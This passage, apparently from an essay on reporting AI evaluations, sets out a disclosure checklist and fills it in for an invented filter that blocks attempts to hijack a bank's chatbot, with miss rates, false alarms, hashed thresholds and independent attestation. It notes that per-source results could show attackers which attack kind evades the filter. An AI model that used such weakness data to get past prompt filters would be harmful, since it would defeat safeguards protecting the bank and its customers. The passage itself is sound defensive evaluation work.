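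8. The threshold, and the date on which the developer fixed it. A threshold chosen after looking at the test results gives error rates that users will probably not get. The same applies to a pass mark. If a company decides after the test that a 5% attack success rate is low enough for release, readers should know that it decided then.

9. Who held the test cases, who has seen them and who paid. Readers needed these facts to judge OpenAI's score on FrontierMath. Similar questions arise for DualChem, on which Scale has tested about 30 models. If it ran them through the developers' online services, those companies' computers have received the questions.

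### The list filled in for a prompt filter

Suppose a company sells a filter that blocks attempts to hijack a bank's customer-service chatbot. Everything in this example is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From July to September 2026, the filter catches at least 80% of attacks in English on this bank's chatbot and flags at most 2% of harmless messages |
| Sources, dates and labels | 40,000 prompts from six public datasets, 2023 to March 2026, with the datasets' own labels; 10,000 random messages to the chatbot from each month, July to September 2026, each labelled by two people |
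| Split | Public prompts: whole templates assigned at random, 80% to training and 20% to test; in a separate test, each dataset left out in turn. Bank messages: by date, one per customer |
| Cut-offs | Base model: February 2026. Training prompts: March 2026. Messages used to set the threshold: May 2026 |
| Overlap | Near-copies of training prompts removed from the random test set. Nine of the 150 attacks in the bank messages match a training prompt; kept, because customers really sent them. Base model's training text not available |
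| Uses of the test | Random test set: 14 versions. Left-out datasets: 3 designs. Bank messages: once |
| Threshold | Fixed on 8 June 2026, to flag 1% of harmless messages from May |
| Holder | An outside contractor, paid by the company, drew and labelled the bank messages and ran the filter. The company received only the totals |

The remaining item is the results:

| Test | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged |
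|---|---|---|
| Random split | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 72 of 6,000 (1.2%) |
| Each public dataset left out | 5%, 9%, 14%, 22%, 31% and 45% | 0.4% to 6.0% |
| Bank, July | 4 of 40 (10%) | 110 of 9,960 (1.1%) |
| Bank, August | 6 of 50 (12%) | 130 of 9,950 (1.3%) |
| Bank, September | 12 of 60 (20%) | 240 of 9,940 (2.4%) |

An advertisement could truthfully say that the filter caught 97% of attacks in a held-out test, but the bank would learn more from the other rows. Over the three months, the filter caught 128 of 150 attacks on the bank's chatbot, or 85%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 91%. If it caught all nine attacks that match a training prompt, it missed 22 of the other 141, or 16%.

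The results therefore narrowly support the claim about attacks. Over the whole period, the filter also flagged 1.6% of harmless messages, within the promised 2%. But the rate exceeded 2% in September, the month that should matter most to a bank deciding in October whether to keep the filter. That month the filter raised 48 correct alarms and 240 false ones, so five out of six alarms were false.

The monthly figures also show which changes are real. The share of missed attacks doubled from July to September, but there were so few attacks that this could easily be chance. The rise in false alarms is far too large to be chance, so the company should look for a change in what customers are asking and reset the threshold.

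The results on the left-out datasets instead help show whether the company could sell the same filter to other businesses. On average, the filter missed 21% of the attacks in an unfamiliar dataset, and a prediction interval for its miss rate on a seventh dataset would run from zero to about 63%. The company therefore has no good basis for promising a detection rate to a new customer.

### Is it too much work?

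Most of the entries are dates, names and counts that a careful developer already has. Labelling takes the most work. At 30 seconds a message, the two people in the example would each need 250 hours to label 30,000 messages. They could each label just the 608 messages that the filter flagged in about five hours, but this would reveal only the false alarms. Somebody has to read many of the messages that the filter passed to find the missed attacks.

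The list requires developers to report which tests they ran, but not to run them all. A small company may not be able to afford every test, and a developer that can train a large model only once may be unable to test on left-out sources. A company that has only a random split can fill in the list in an afternoon and write "not tested" beside later data and new sources. Its customers would then know that the 97% applies only to prompts like those in the six public datasets.

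The amount of detail can also depend on the stakes. Companies that sign the EU's Code accept that the detail in their reports should be proportionate to the risk, and the Code allows simpler procedures for small companies. It also exempts lighter tests during development from the full standard. A similar division would work here, with a short version of the list for routine updates and the full list for each new model or major claim.

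### Would the details spoil a private test?

Dates, counts and the rule used to split the data reveal almost nothing about the prompts, but the sources are more sensitive. If a developer knows which supplier wrote the hidden prompts, it can buy similar ones from that supplier for training. Publishing results by source can also help attackers. In the example, an attacker who learned which dataset had a 45% miss rate would know what kind of attack to try first.

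The holder can replace the names with letters and still publish every result, including the worst. A regulator or an outside evaluator can see the names in private. The Code lists the secure release of test data and code to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility, so a company can share its tests without publishing them.

Developers can also learn much more about what to fix from results broken down by source than from a single average, which makes the same test a less reliable measure of the next version. To limit this, the holder of the test set can give the developer only a pass or fail until the product is released, then publish the full results and replace the test cases.

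### Can a developer fill in the list and change nothing?

A checklist question such as "Did you prevent leakage?" would invite empty assurances, because researchers do not always do what their papers promise. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. When asked, 93% of the authors did not share it.

A report that covers the items on the list therefore makes claims that could be shown to be false. If it says that the tuning data ends in May 2026 and the test data begins in July 2026, anyone with access to the files can check both dates. Developers also have some reason to be careful, because a wrong date is more embarrassing than a vague assurance.

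Even so, readers of a report usually don't have the files, and some leakage can't be found without them, as in the civil-war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan examined. A developer who believed its data was clean could fill in every item and still be wrong.

Before the test, developers can, with almost no effort, publish a cryptographic hash of a file that contains the threshold and the claim. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. When the developer releases the file after the test, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several files and later reveal only the most convenient one, so all the hashes should go in a single public register under the developer's name.

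### Attestation by an independent evaluator

For the other items, an outside evaluator could inspect the files and publish a signed statement about them without revealing the prompts. The evaluator could compare the dates, repeat the search for near-copies, count the test runs in the logs and confirm that the split followed the stated rule.

Reproducing research results is slow. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal special issue whose editors tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers on predicting children's lives. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, they had succeeded for seven. Confirming the dates and counts in a report takes much less work, because the checker doesn't have to rebuild the system or get the same score.

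The evaluator also has to be independent. The Code defines an independent external party as one that does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and whose conclusions the company does not control. A single paid contract, like the one in the example, does not necessarily make a contractor dependent, but a contractor that earns most of its income from one AI company probably is. The contract should at least guarantee that the evaluator can publish an unfavourable finding, and the report should state the fee.

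The signed statement should make clear what the evaluator cannot verify. The evaluator can confirm that the logs record one run on the bank's messages, but cannot rule out that someone made an unlogged copy. The evaluator also cannot rule out contamination of a base model without access to its training data, which the filter's developer may not have either. In that case the best available evidence is the date of the test cases, and the evaluator can check that the messages come from July or later.
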